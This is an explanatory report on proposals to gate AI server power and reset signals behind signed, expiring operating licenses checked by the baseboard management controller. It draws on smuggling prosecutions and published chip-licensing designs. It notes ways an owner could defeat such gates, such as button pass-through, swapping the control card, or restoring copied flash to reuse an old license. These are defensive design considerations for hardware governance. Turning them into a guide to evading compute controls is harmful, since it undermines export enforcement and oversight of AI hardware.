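# License checks on server power and reset control as a way to enforce rules on AI hardware

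## What is a license gate on server power, and what is it meant to prevent?

A license gate on server power is a proposed control that would keep an AI server switched off unless it holds a valid, signed permission to run. The proposal builds on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that practically every data-center server already has on or attached to its main board. The BMC monitors and controls the server whether or not the main processor is running. It has its own processor, memory and firmware (the built-in software that a device runs from the moment it starts), and usually its own network port. If the BMC's control over power depended on a license that expires, a server that reached someone unauthorized would in principle become useless soon after its license expired.

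Data centers use baseboard management controllers (BMCs) because an operator with ten thousand servers cannot send a technician to press a button every time one hangs. A BMC runs on standby power, which is available whenever the server is plugged in, so it starts before everything else and keeps running when the rest of the machine is off. Operators use it to read temperatures, install firmware, and turn on, turn off, or reset the server. They send these commands over a management network, which they normally keep separate from the network that carries the server's ordinary traffic. Intel and other manufacturers first published the older standard for these commands, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), in 1998. IPMI uses compact binary messages. Redfish, a later standard from the industry body DMTF, lets management software send the same sorts of commands as web requests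 over an encrypted connection.

An AI server's host consists of its main processors and the operating system they run. Its accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), do most of the AI computation. A common layout has two host processors and eight accelerators. Network cards connect the server to others, since training a large model takes many servers at once. The baseboard management controller (BMC) does none of this work, but it helps power up the components that do.

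### A server that stays off

Suppose a manufacturer sells a server to a company in Southeast Asia, and the server ends up in a data hall in China. When a technician plugs it in, standby power starts the BMC, and its firmware checks storage for an operating license, a signed file that permits one identified machine to run for a stated time or amount of work. The license that came with the server has expired, and the license authority, whose keys sign these files, has not issued another. The technician presses the power button and then tries a Redfish command, but the BMC withholds power from the host and the accelerators both times. The BMC itself stays on, so a lawful owner with an expired license could still load a new one.

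This sequence is an extrapolation. The detailed published designs put the license check inside the AI chip and include little about the BMC. Moving the check to the BMC adds an existing power switch to those designs.

An operating license differs from an export license, although the same server may need both. An export license is a government's permission to ship goods to a particular destination. The US Department of Commerce requires one for sending advanced accelerators, or servers that contain them, to China or Hong Kong, and since January 2026 it has considered some applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. But an export license is a legal document, and a server that leaves the country without one works just as well as a server that has one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level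 Governance of AI Compute*, argues that export controls in general presuppose a way to check who uses a chip after the sale but do not provide one. An operating license is an attempt to fill that gap, because the server needs it to run.

### Where the idea comes from

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes operating licenses for AI chips. A dedicated security module would make the chip's operation depend on a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, much as some software stops working when its license lapses. The report's broader term, "on-chip governance mechanisms", covers mechanisms in chips "or associated hardware", which could include a baseboard management controller (BMC), though the architecture it sketches puts the module on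 the chip. The report also suggests an early version in which a firmware update would link the operating license to the terms of the export license.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND proposed a similar mechanism in the same year. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) credits both groups with the idea, which he calls offline licensing. Under this scheme, hardware stops unless it periodically receives a new license, which can be delivered without a network connection. In Petrie's version, the license is a small file that lets one specified chip run for a set number of clock cycles. His example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which is roughly a week of running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second.

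Under offline licensing, the authority does not have to reach the machine, because the server stops unless it receives a new license file. A remote kill switch, by contrast, relies on the authority sending a shutdown command, which the holder of a smuggled server can block by unplugging the network cable. A lawful owner whose servers have no outside connection can still get licenses. Petrie suggests that such an owner could collect the device identifiers, send them to the regulator by e-mail or through a web portal, and load the licenses that come back.

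Petrie's immediate aim for the license gate is to make stolen or smuggled chips useless, which would remove most of the reason for stealing or smuggling them. He also wants a regulator to be able to halt computation on chips that nobody has stolen, by withholding new licenses if dangerous capabilities turned up in an AI system. Aarne, Fist and Withers add the case of an owner who acquired chips lawfully but refuses a verification process that the law requires. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a longer-term aim, which is to help governments cooperate more readily on AI safety rules because each could count on the rules being enforceable against the others. They present licensing as a measure for when the risks warrant it or for dealings with less trusted actors, not as a default for every chip.

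These aims require different things of a license authority, so a gate that serves one well could be quite unsuitable for the other. To disable a smuggled server, the authority has to know which machines are missing and withhold only their licenses. To halt computation generally, it has to withhold licenses even from owners who have broken no rule, and their servers will keep running until the licenses already issued expire.

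### Servers in the smuggling cases

The 2024 proposals focused on chips. But the American prosecutions that followed have often involved complete servers, which is the main practical argument for looking at the server's own controls.

The U.S. Department of Justice announced the largest case in a March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of a US server manufacturer, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The release does not name the manufacturer, but Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* identifies it as Supermicro. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final user and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and a logistics firm repacked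 servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. They do not allege in the indictment that all $2.5 billion worth reached China.

The defendants allegedly prepared for inspections by setting out thousands of non-working replica servers where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones. The manufacturer's auditors visited one of these warehouses in August 2025. Some of the same replicas appeared again at a Department of Commerce inspection, after the broker and an associate had used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. These are all allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

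The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a second case from the same month that also involved complete servers, but this hardware never shipped. In October 2023, one of the three defendants, acting in the name of a Thai company, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with a controlled chip. The chip's manufacturer tried and failed to confirm the final user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. An attempt to order 500 more in April 2024 also fell through. If the complaint is right, ordinary paperwork checks were enough to stop these orders, and a license gate would have added nothing.

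Two later cases fit the same pattern. In August 2026, authorities in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers built around Nvidia's B300, a recent accelerator. Of those servers, 74 reached China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* recalls that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had insisted machines of this class were too big to smuggle. The alleged smugglers used forklifts and shipping containers. On October 1, the Justice Department announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, whom it accuses of helping to ship more than $300 million worth of servers to China, partly through Malaysia and Singapore.

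Licensing the server also makes sense because the manufacturer assembles, numbers and sells it as a unit, and export rules apply to servers that contain controlled chips as well as to the chips themselves. In the common eight-accelerator layout, one gate with one license to renew would cover all eight. The weakness is that a gate in the server no longer controls an accelerator once somebody removes it. Chips are also shipped separately from servers. GZERO Media mentions a 2025 Texas case in which a ring allegedly stripped Nvidia's labels from $160 million worth of chip shipments.

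A license gate would not have prevented the deception in the Liaw case, but it would have forced the front company to keep it up for as long as the servers were to run. At present, a smuggler only has to get through the sale and a few audits. According to prosecutors, the servers were already in China by the August audit, so even if the auditors had recognized the replicas, they could not have affected the real machines. With expiring licenses, the authority could then have stopped renewing them, and the servers would have shut down one by one. But the front company, as the owner on record, could have requested licenses in its own name and forwarded the files to China, where the servers would have accepted them. Petrie acknowledges that smuggled chips would need false license applications, and he relies on random inspections to expose them. Aarne, Fist and Withers also want ownership tracking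 and some form of inspection alongside the mechanism.

### How much hardware is involved

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Isabel Juniewicz of the research group Epoch AI, gives the most careful public estimate of the computing power smuggled into China. Its median estimate through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the computing power in the country, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The median would amount to about 80,000 servers if all the chips were H100s in eight-chip servers, and fewer if some were newer chips.

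Other evidence also points to smuggling, but the amount remains uncertain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate of over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware reaching China. It has not published a chip count, but Tom's Hardware converts the figure to between 1.5 and 2.1 million GPUs, depending on the model, by assuming that all of the power goes to the GPUs. The count is lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of the server or the cooling.

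Nvidia disputes the importance of this smuggling. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, the company puts diversion at less than half of one percent of controlled products "in recent court cases" and calls it "a drop in the bucket". Court cases count only the smuggling that investigators caught, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in a low figure. But the two positions can be partly reconciled, because several hundred thousand accelerators can be a small share of Nvidia's worldwide sales and still be a large share of China's supply, which is what matters for export controls.

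These figures do not include Chinese customers who rent computing power in other countries' data centers. A power gate that checked only for a valid license would not affect those customers, because the servers they use are where they are supposed to be.

### What exists today

No working license gate of this kind on AI servers is publicly known. Ansari's April 2026 survey of twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI lists hardware-enabled enforcement among the technologies that do "not yet exist at governance grade". Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on a tool for locating its chips, which would do less than a gate. It had not released the tool when Tom's Hardware reported on the China Telecom find.

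The components are more familiar. Aarne, Fist and Withers note that some commercial products already use hardware operating licenses. Petrie points to Nvidia's documentation for the H100, which describes a separate security device that authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU may boot. He guessed that a firmware-only proof of concept for on-chip licensing would take about three months and a sturdier version six. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated eighteen months to four years for a hardened security module. Most of the difference is the extra work of protecting the license check from an owner who has physical access to the machine and wants to remove the check. A smuggled server always has such an owner, and Aarne, Fist and Withers warn that commercial security features are mostly not designed to resist one.

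## Which power and reset signals could a license check hold?

A license check could hold any signal that an AI server needs to start, as long as a component other than the host controls it. These signals are the request to turn on, the signals that enable the main supply voltages, the host's reset line (a wire that, while active, keeps a chip from starting), and the power and reset signals of the accelerators. The BMC controls some of these steps directly and sends requests to another chip to carry out others. It can observe a few steps but not control them, so a different chip would have to hold the signals there.

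### The card that carries the controller

On many servers the BMC is a chip on the main board. On others it is on a plug-in card called the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, publishes the standard for these cards. Antmicro (2025), an engineering firm that builds such cards, says the standard is both electrical and mechanical. So a manufacturer can use the same management and security hardware in many different servers.

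*Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these cards in detail. Engineers at Lenovo and Cloudflare designed it for servers in general, so its power-on sequence ends with the host and does not cover accelerators. On the card, the BMC runs the management software. A root of trust, a small security chip whose behavior the design assumes to be correct, checks firmware signatures. A programmable logic chip combines and relays simple on-off signals according to a file the manufacturer loads. A second logic chip sits on the server's main board.

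The card's power and reset signals all reach the main board through one connector. A manufacturer could therefore add a gate on the host's power by changing only the card, although an owner could also swap the card.

### From the mains to a host that is ready to start

Plugging in the server turns on only its standby supply. In the Argus design, the power supplies deliver 12 volts to the main board, and an electronic fuse there passes the current to the card if the card is fully seated. Regulators on the card then power the BMC and the root of trust. The root of trust starts first and verifies its own firmware. It then verifies the BMC's firmware and releases the BMC's reset line, so the BMC does not control its own start. Finally, it verifies the host's startup firmware, which the card also stores, and releases a reset line that runs to the main board.

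Once the BMC is running, it reads a small memory chip that identifies the main board. It can also authenticate the board cryptographically, but Nguyen and colleagues make that optional. If the BMC does not recognize the board, it starts in a minimal configuration and the sequence halts. Otherwise the card switches on a signal named standby enable, which powers up the main board's standby circuits. When those voltages are within limits, the main board signals back and the card's logic chip releases the standby reset. The host is then off but ready to start.

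The card fully controls the standby enable signal and can withdraw it later, which Nguyen and colleagues call a virtual reseat. When it does, every supply voltage on the main board falls to less than 5% of its normal value and stays there until the signal returns. A card of this design can therefore already keep a whole main board without power for as long as its firmware withholds the signal.

### The request to turn on

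A request for main power can come from the front button, a remote command, or the server itself if it is set to turn on when power returns after an outage. A license gate in the BMC has to cover all three routes, because the holder of a smuggled server can use any route it misses.

Remote commands go through the BMC's software. Nvidia and others adapt OpenBMC, an open-source Linux system for BMCs. Its *Phosphor State Manager Documentation* covers the program that handles power requests. According to OpenBMC's design notes, the BMC's web server translates an operator's Redfish reset command into a request to change the state of the host or the chassis (the power supplies, fans and other hardware around the host).

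An optional setting in this program already makes it reject every request for the host or chassis, except a request to turn off, until the BMC has finished starting. A firmware change alone could add a valid license as a second condition for accepting these requests.

Once the BMC accepts a request, the next steps depend on the board. An older version of OpenBMC's notes on servers with x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make, lists the wires involved. The BMC has outputs for power and reset. Its inputs include one that shows whether the power supply is working properly and another that shows whether the host has finished its startup tests. At this step, the BMC in effect presses the power button electronically to request main power, then checks whether it arrives. OpenBMC's *X86 power control* requires the power control program either to achieve the requested result or to log the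 failure it detected.

The front button can sometimes work without the BMC's software. In Argus it leads to the card's logic chip. But OpenBMC's older x86 program relied on a pass-through feature in the AST2500, a BMC chip, that connects the button to the power output inside the chip, so a press can reach the main board without the software doing anything. OpenBMC later added an option for the software to copy button presses to the output, according to its change log. A gate would have to disable any hardware pass-through, since otherwise the button would still work even if the BMC refused every Redfish command.

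An automatic restart needs no button press or command. *OpenBMC Server Power Recovery* (Geissler, 2021) lists the policies that OpenBMC has to support: take no action (the default), always turn the server on, always turn it off, or return it to its state before the failure. An operator chooses one through Redfish. If the host is already running when the BMC starts, the BMC ignores the policy. OpenBMC also holds back the restart during a brownout, when mains power is too weak for the whole server but the BMC still has power.

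In this case the BMC both makes the decision and issues the request, but not in every server. In a chassis that holds blades or other densely packed servers, a controller for the whole chassis applies the policy instead, according to Lenovo's *Configuring the power restore policy*. A gate in each server's BMC would also have to check requests from that controller.

### The main supplies and the host's reset line

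A processor needs several supply voltages. Power sequencing means turning them on in the required order and checking each one before turning on the next. In Argus, the logic chip on the main board does this, but only after the BMC grants permission for the whole start. Nguyen and colleagues describe the host's power-on request as typically blocked "until a BMC grant", which leaves time for the BMC to boot and for security checks to finish. A license check could hold this grant without new wiring, because the main board already waits for it.

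Oxide, which designs its own servers and racks, gives the management hardware more control over power. In Oxide's *RFD 88*, a service processor replaces the BMC and handles nearly all power supervision and sequencing. The exception is that the host processor sets the voltage of two of its own supplies by sending instructions directly to their regulators, while the service processor normally only observes those voltages. The service processor still turns these regulators on and off, so it could keep them off if there were no license. Oxide also expects the sequencing logic to leave the host's supplies off if the processor is missing or electrically incompatible, and a license check would add another condition to that logic.

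The work needed to add the condition depends on the logic chips. Antmicro's reference design, built to the DC-SCM standard, uses two programmable chips, one on the card and one on the main board, to carry many control signals over a single fast link. Developers can reroute the signals or add simple control logic by loading new files into the chips, so a permission signal on such a server would not need its own wire.

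Open Compute Project's *Project Tahoe DC-SCM Board Specification* (2023), written by the chip company Axiado, describes a card that combines the BMC and the root of trust in one Axiado processor, which also controls resets and power enables. The result of a license check would go from one part of that chip to another, so the card would not need the link for this purpose.

Once the power supplies are steady, the host leaves reset and its processors begin to run the startup firmware. The BMC can command another reset at any time. The host can also reset itself with its power still on, and the BMC observes this warm reset but does not control it. OpenBMC's x86 program detects warm resets from a change in the startup-complete signal or, on some systems, from a dedicated platform-reset signal. It may miss some of them. AMD does not document which kinds of processor reset an outside chip can detect,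 so Oxide lists this as an open question.

Reboots do not always include the power-on step. OpenBMC once cut main power whenever it rebooted the host, but it now supports reboots that leave the power on. The BMC can also restart separately, and OpenBMC treats it as critical that this never turns off a running host. If the license check ran only when somebody requested main power, a busy server might go months without one.

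### How far the BMC's control reaches on the accelerator board

Nvidia's DGX H100 is a complete server whose eight GPUs sit on a separate tray. Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* gives a different procedure for activating new firmware in each group of components, and the differences indicate where their power comes from. For the BMC, the operator resets the BMC alone. The GPU tray and the host's startup firmware need a power cycle of the chassis. For the external roots of trust and the programmable logic chips, the operator has to disconnect all the power supplies from the mains. (An external root of trust is a security chip separate from the component it protects.)

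The likely explanation is that the GPU tray runs on the main power that the BMC can switch, while the security and logic chips stay on whenever the server is plugged in. This is consistent with a Dell support page for a PowerEdge server with the same kind of GPU board. According to the page, the board is absent from the BMC's inventory by design when the server is off.

The GPU tray also has its own management controller, which Nvidia abbreviates as HMC. Arm's server management requirements (2024) use the general term satellite management controller for this kind of chip. The HMC has a separate entry in the server's Redfish interface, but it is not fully independent of the server's BMC. Nvidia's *Known Issues* says that a cold reset of the BMC may also reset the HMC. For firmware updates, Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support* tells operators to target the whole tray even when updating only one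 component on it.

The server's BMC can therefore control power to the whole tray, at least by switching the chassis on or off. It can probably reach individual GPUs only through the HMC. It is hard to tell from public documents which chip drives the GPUs' reset lines. It is most likely the HMC or a logic chip on the tray, and in either case the server's BMC could not control the lines directly.

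Plug-in accelerator cards, by contrast, normally get their reset signal from the main board through the slot. A DC-SCM card might not be able to hold that signal directly, because the connector in Argus carries the reset for PCI Express, the standard link between a host and its plug-in devices, only from the main board to the DC-SCM card. To hold an accelerator's reset, the DC-SCM card would have to send a permission signal to the main board's logic chip, which would drive the reset line.

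Some accelerator cards also sequence their own power supplies. Intel (2019) describes a card whose onboard controller manages the whole power-on and power-off sequence, though the card has a programmable chip rather than a GPU. A server's BMC could cut the power to such a card but would have no part in the sequence.

Next, the accelerator runs its own firmware check, which the BMC does not control either. The host's operating system then loads the driver, the software through which programs use the GPU. The BMC can observe the GPU's condition during this step, but it does not request or command the loading. A license check in the driver would add little because the owner controls the host's software.

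Differences between server models might matter less for BMC firmware than for wiring. Singh (2026) explains in *nvidia-pcm* that Nvidia used to build separate BMC firmware for platforms that often shared 90% or more of their hardware. Its firmware can now identify the platform at startup and choose the right settings, so several related models can use the same file. Nvidia could in principle add a license check to all of them in one release, but Dell and other companies that supply their own BMC firmware would each have to add the check themselves.

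A license check would also need a rule for hardware it does not recognize. Nvidia's tool applies default settings in that case so that the system keeps working, whereas Argus halts the power-on sequence.

### Reset until the firmware passes a check

Servers already use something close to a license gate. A security chip keeps a processor in reset until the processor's firmware passes a signature check. A processor in reset runs no instructions, so altered firmware cannot interfere with the check.

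In Argus, the root of trust reads the BMC's firmware and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the firmware changes. It then uses a stored key to check that the manufacturer signed that hash. If the signature is valid, the root of trust releases the BMC's reset line, then checks the host's startup firmware in a similar way. It can also monitor and filter traffic to the firmware memory, so an attacker cannot simply replace the firmware after the check.

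Nguyen and colleagues are not quite consistent about when the host's main board is released from reset. In one step, the root of trust releases the board's reset line before the BMC has booted. In another, the BMC boots and completes its security checks before the release. The root of trust probably signals the release first, and the card's logic chip passes it on to the main board only when the standby voltages are steady. For the BMC to check the license, the final release has to come after the BMC starts.

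The security chip that authenticates an H100's firmware does a similar job for the GPU. Nvidia calls it the CEC in the product brief that Petrie quotes, which covers a plug-in card version of the H100. The chip also uses a one-way counter to stop older firmware from loading (rollback protection) and lets Nvidia withdraw a signing key (key revocation). It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the CEC holds the GPU's reset line or blocks access to the firmware memory, but either would keep the GPU from starting.

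A signature check shows only that the manufacturer approved the firmware. It gives the same result on every server with that firmware, whoever owns it, until somebody revokes the key. A smuggled server passes because its firmware is genuine. A license check would add the machine's identity, a limit on how long or how much it may run, and a signature from the license authority, which need not be the manufacturer.

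The license check cannot replace the firmware check. In Petrie's design, the chip looks for a license only after it has verified its firmware, because the firmware contains the regulator's public key. An owner who could alter the firmware could replace that key with their own and sign their own licenses. On a server like Argus, the root of trust would verify the BMC's firmware, and the BMC would then verify the license before granting power to the host. The root of trust would not need to change.

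A manufacturer could instead put the license check in the root of trust. This would keep the decision out of the BMC's much larger software, where an attacker has more places to look for a flaw. The BMC would still have to fetch the license and pass it along, since the root of trust has no network connection of its own.

The two checks also differ in what happens after a failure. When firmware turns out to be corrupt, the root of trust can often restore a good copy by itself. It can't replace an expired license, so the processor stays in reset until a new one arrives from an issuer outside the server. A lawful server should rarely fail a signature check, but it will need a new license every time the old one expires.

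### Possible gate points

The table assumes a server in which the BMC starts normally and finds no valid license. Its entries extend the published designs, because none of them includes a license check.

| Gate point | What stops | What still runs | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC refuses the power-on command | New starts by remote command or automatic restart, and by the front button if its signal goes through the BMC's software | The BMC, standby circuits, and any host that is already on | BMC firmware, plus a logic or board change if the button bypasses the BMC |
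| Sequencing logic requires a permission signal | The host's main supplies, and accelerators that depend on them | The BMC, root of trust and standby circuits | BMC firmware and usually a new logic file, plus a board change if no wire or link can carry the signal |
| Root of trust holds host reset | The host's processors, and with them any use of the accelerators through that host | The BMC and root of trust, and on some boards the fans and main supplies | Root-of-trust firmware, plus a board change if the chip does not already control host reset |
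| Accelerator board power is withheld | Every accelerator on the board | The host, storage, network cards and BMC | BMC firmware or logic, plus a board change if the accelerators have no separate power switch |
| Accelerator reset is held | The accelerators, singly if each has its own reset line | The host, the BMC, and probably the accelerator board's own controller | Firmware on the accelerator board's controller or root of trust, or logic on the main board for plug-in cards |

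A refusal in the BMC is the easiest option to add, because OpenBMC already has a place for it, but it is also the easiest to leave incomplete. It works only on requests that reach the BMC's software, so an overlooked route to the power output leaves the server usable. With a permission signal, the host stays off unless the BMC sends the signal, so it also stays off if the BMC crashes or somebody removes it. This makes the gate more secure, but a broken BMC also stops a lawful server. Argus already has this risk, since its host waits for the BMC's grant with or without a license.

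A license check could hold the host's reset through a chip that is already designed to keep processors from starting, so the hardware change could be small. But a check on the host would no longer control a GPU board that somebody removes, and it would also disable ordinary parts of the machine that export rules may not restrict.

Gates on the accelerators would leave the host running, so the owner could still use it to retrieve stored data or request a new license. They would also stop the computation that the controls are meant to restrict, even if some other component started the host. It is less clear that the DGX H100 has the hardware for these gates. Nvidia's update instructions link the GPU tray to chassis power and do not show that the BMC can turn off the tray while leaving the host on. If the tray has no separate switch, Nvidia would have to add one to the board, and servers already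 in use would need replacement hardware.

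## How would the license check work, step by step?

The most complete public description of a license check is Petrie's 2024 design, which runs in the AI chip's firmware. A server's BMC could follow nearly the same steps. The BMC would need a security chip to handle the parts that an owner must not be able to alter, and it would have to count hours because it cannot reliably measure computation.

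### Petrie's design for the chip

A license in this design contains the chip's identifier, a license number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. The regulator signs these three fields with a secret private key. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Changing a single digit in any field makes the license invalid.

The check begins once the chip has verified its own firmware.

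1. The chip looks for a license in its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. It accepts a license only if the device identity matches its own, the license number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example), and the signature is valid.
2. If it finds no such license, it sends an error message requesting one and refuses to compute.
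3. If it finds one, it records the license number as used and then adds the allowance to a meter. The owner can now use the chip normally.
4. The meter falls as clock cycles pass. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

In step 3, the chip records the number before adding the allowance so that an owner can't reuse a license by cutting the power between the two. The drawback is that a lawful owner loses one license if the power fails at that moment.

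The 10<sup>15</sup> cycles in Petrie's example license would last 11.6 days at 1 billion cycles a second, or 5.8 days at 2 billion. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they follow running time closely, which is enough for a mechanism that only turns chips on or off. A chip tends to have several clocks, so its firmware could compare them and discard the remaining allowance if they disagreed.

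Turning off the chip erases the unused part of its current license. An owner who restarts a chip one day into a six-day license loses the other five days, so it helps if the chip can store several licenses in advance. To keep the unused part through a restart, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner cannot. That is harder to provide than a count of used licenses, which only has to increase.

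Even that record could run out of space. Petrie suggests keeping it in fuses, which are bits that a chip can set once and never clear, and he guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used one fuse, 100 fuses would last about 19 months on a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second, and less if the chip restarted. They would last longer if each license allowed more cycles. Petrie could not tell from Nvidia's documentation how much room the H100 has for this record.

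For a chip without suitable memory, he proposes that the chip instead create a request containing random data each time it starts. The regulator would then sign a reply to that particular request.

### The same check in a BMC

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests replacing the BMC with a version that could enforce rules on accelerator use. The protocol below is an extrapolation from that suggestion and from Petrie's chip designs.

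Some of the interface already exists. DMTF's Redfish standard includes a format for licenses, and manufacturers use license files to unlock features. Lenovo's *Resource License* gives the address of a license called BMC_Premier. HPE's own BMC can hold only one license at a time, according to the company's *iLO License service*. None of these licenses controls the server's power, but a power gate could reuse the software that operators already have for managing licenses on a BMC.

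*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes an exchange that the license check can follow. In that design, circuits inside the chip each create a nonce (a number used once) and accept only a license made for that nonce. On a server like Argus, the exchange might go as follows.

1. The root of trust verifies the BMC's firmware, and the BMC starts on standby power. It withholds the grant that the host's power-on sequence waits for.
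2. The BMC, or a root of trust attached to it, creates a nonce and puts it in a request with the server's identity. The security chip signs the request with a private key that never leaves it.
3. The operator's management software collects the request and forwards it to the license authority.
4. The authority verifies the request, looks up the server and its registered owner, and decides whether to approve it. If it does, it signs a license containing the same nonce.
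5. The operator loads the license. The gate checks the signature, identity, nonce and license number, then records the number as used and deletes the nonce. The BMC now permits power-on.
6. Before the license ends, the gate creates a new nonce, and the exchange repeats while the server keeps running.

A request and the license issued in response could contain the following fields. All the values are invented, and the 30-day term is a placeholder.

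```
LICENSE REQUEST
Server identity:        SRV-004218
Nonce:                  7c1e94b05fa2386dd90b47e1c2a85f36
Last license used:      41
BMC firmware version:   3.2
Signature:              [made with the server's private key]

OPERATING LICENSE
Server identity:        SRV-004218
Nonce:                  7c1e94b05fa2386dd90b47e1c2a85f36
License number:         42
Time of signing:        2026-10-07 09:00 UTC
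Expires:                2026-11-06 09:00 UTC
Powered-on limit:       720 hours
Signature:              [made with the authority's private key]
```

Because the request includes the firmware version, it serves as a simple form of attestation, a signed report from a device about which firmware it is running. The authority could refuse a server whose firmware has a known flaw. It could also attach conditions that aren't built into the server. Petrie would let regulators ask for the owner, location and purpose, and Petrie and Aarne suggest making renewal depend on showing auditors that earlier use followed the rules.

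DMTF's format has fields for an expiry date and a list of authorized devices, but none for a nonce. A manufacturer could get around this by putting the whole signed license in the text string that the operator uploads.

After step 5, the server needs no contact with the authority until renewal. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, makes it a design rule to separate the slow online process that issues licenses from the fast local process that enforces them. Under that rule, nothing in the local process may depend on reaching the online one.

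Restarts are easier to handle on a BMC than on a chip. In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance starts at zero every time the chip gets power, so every restart needs a new license. A BMC stays on while the host is off, so it could keep the license and the remaining balance through ordinary shutdowns and reboots. It would lose them only when somebody unplugged the server or the mains power failed. If licenses were lost in a power cut, an entire data center would need new ones before it could start again.

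Saving the license avoids that problem but lets an owner reuse an old license. The owner could copy the BMC's flash memory while the license was fresh and write the copy back a month later. The BMC would then read the old license, the matching old nonce and a full balance, and the license would pass the check. A nonce is therefore enough by itself only if the gate makes a new one after every loss of power. A license that survives a power cut also needs a counter that the owner cannot turn back.

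A simpler scheme would use firmware updates as the license. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a security processor that blocks its AI chip unless the processor regularly installs an update, for example every three months. A BMC could do the same, and the server's owner would also get security fixes. However, one firmware file normally works on every server of the same model, so the authority could not stop a single smuggled server unless it issued a separate file for each server.

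### Days, hours or computation

A license can limit calendar time, powered-on time, or the amount of work the accelerators do.

A license limited by calendar time is the easiest to administer. It ends on its expiry date whether or not the server has been running, so the authority knows when a missing server should stop. The server needs a clock that its owner cannot set back.

A license that counts powered-on time doesn't require the BMC to know the date. The BMC can measure this time well because it can observe whether the host has main power, and DMTF's format already has a field for the remaining duration of such a license. The drawback for export enforcement is that the hours don't run down while a server is being shipped, so a server that spent two months in transit would arrive with its whole allowance.

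The running total also has to survive a power cut. For counters in chips, O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the value at intervals, such as once an hour, because saving every change would be slow and would wear out flash memory. A capacitor would supply enough power for a final save when the mains fails. They also suggest rounding the count up at each start. If a BMC saved its total hourly and added an extra hour after every power cut, an owner would gain nothing by cutting the power just before a save.

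Accelerator work is the closest of the three to what the rules are meant to restrict. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce a list from the RAND report of quantities a chip could meter, including arithmetic operations, transfers to memory, traffic between chips, and energy. Traffic between chips indicates training or inference spread over many accelerators. A license based on such a meter could cap a large training run while using almost none of an idle server's allowance.

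A BMC measures this poorly because it is outside the accelerator. It can read power and temperature, but it relies on the GPU tray's controller for anything else. GPUs have performance counters for operations and memory traffic, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset them. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, since manufacturers designed them for debugging.

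Power use is the only indicator of work that the BMC could measure without the accelerator's help. But the reading for the whole server includes the fans and host processors, and Ansari notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. For a trustworthy count of operations, the accelerator would have to produce and sign the count itself. An accelerator that could do this would already have much of what it needs to check the license.

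This limitation matters little for disabling smuggled servers. Petrie's clock cycles are mostly a proxy for running time, so a BMC that counts hours works nearly as well.

A license could also combine a date with an hours limit, as the sample does. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so the hours limit never affects a lawful owner whose clock is right. An owner who froze the clock would still run out of hours, and the license for a server left in a container would still expire on its date.

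### What the BMC needs from a security chip

Petrie gives high importance to firmware verification with rollback protection and to memory that an attacker cannot easily change. He gives medium importance to attestation, redundant meters and tamper protection. A gate in the BMC needs much the same features. Two kinds of security chip, the root of trust and the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), could supply what the BMC lacks. A TPM is a standard chip that stores keys and counters and signs statements about the machine. A server's TPM usually serves the host, so the BMC might need its own.

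| Requirement | What a typical BMC has | What a security chip must add |
|---|---|---|
| An identity that nobody can forge | Serial numbers, often in memory that an owner could rewrite | A private key that stays inside the TPM or root of trust |
| A counter that only goes up | Ordinary flash memory, which an owner can copy and restore | A TPM counter, or fuses in the root of trust |
| A trustworthy clock | A clock that the operator can set | A protected timer, corrected by the signed time in each license |
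| A protected copy of the authority's public key | A copy in its firmware | A root of trust that rejects altered firmware |
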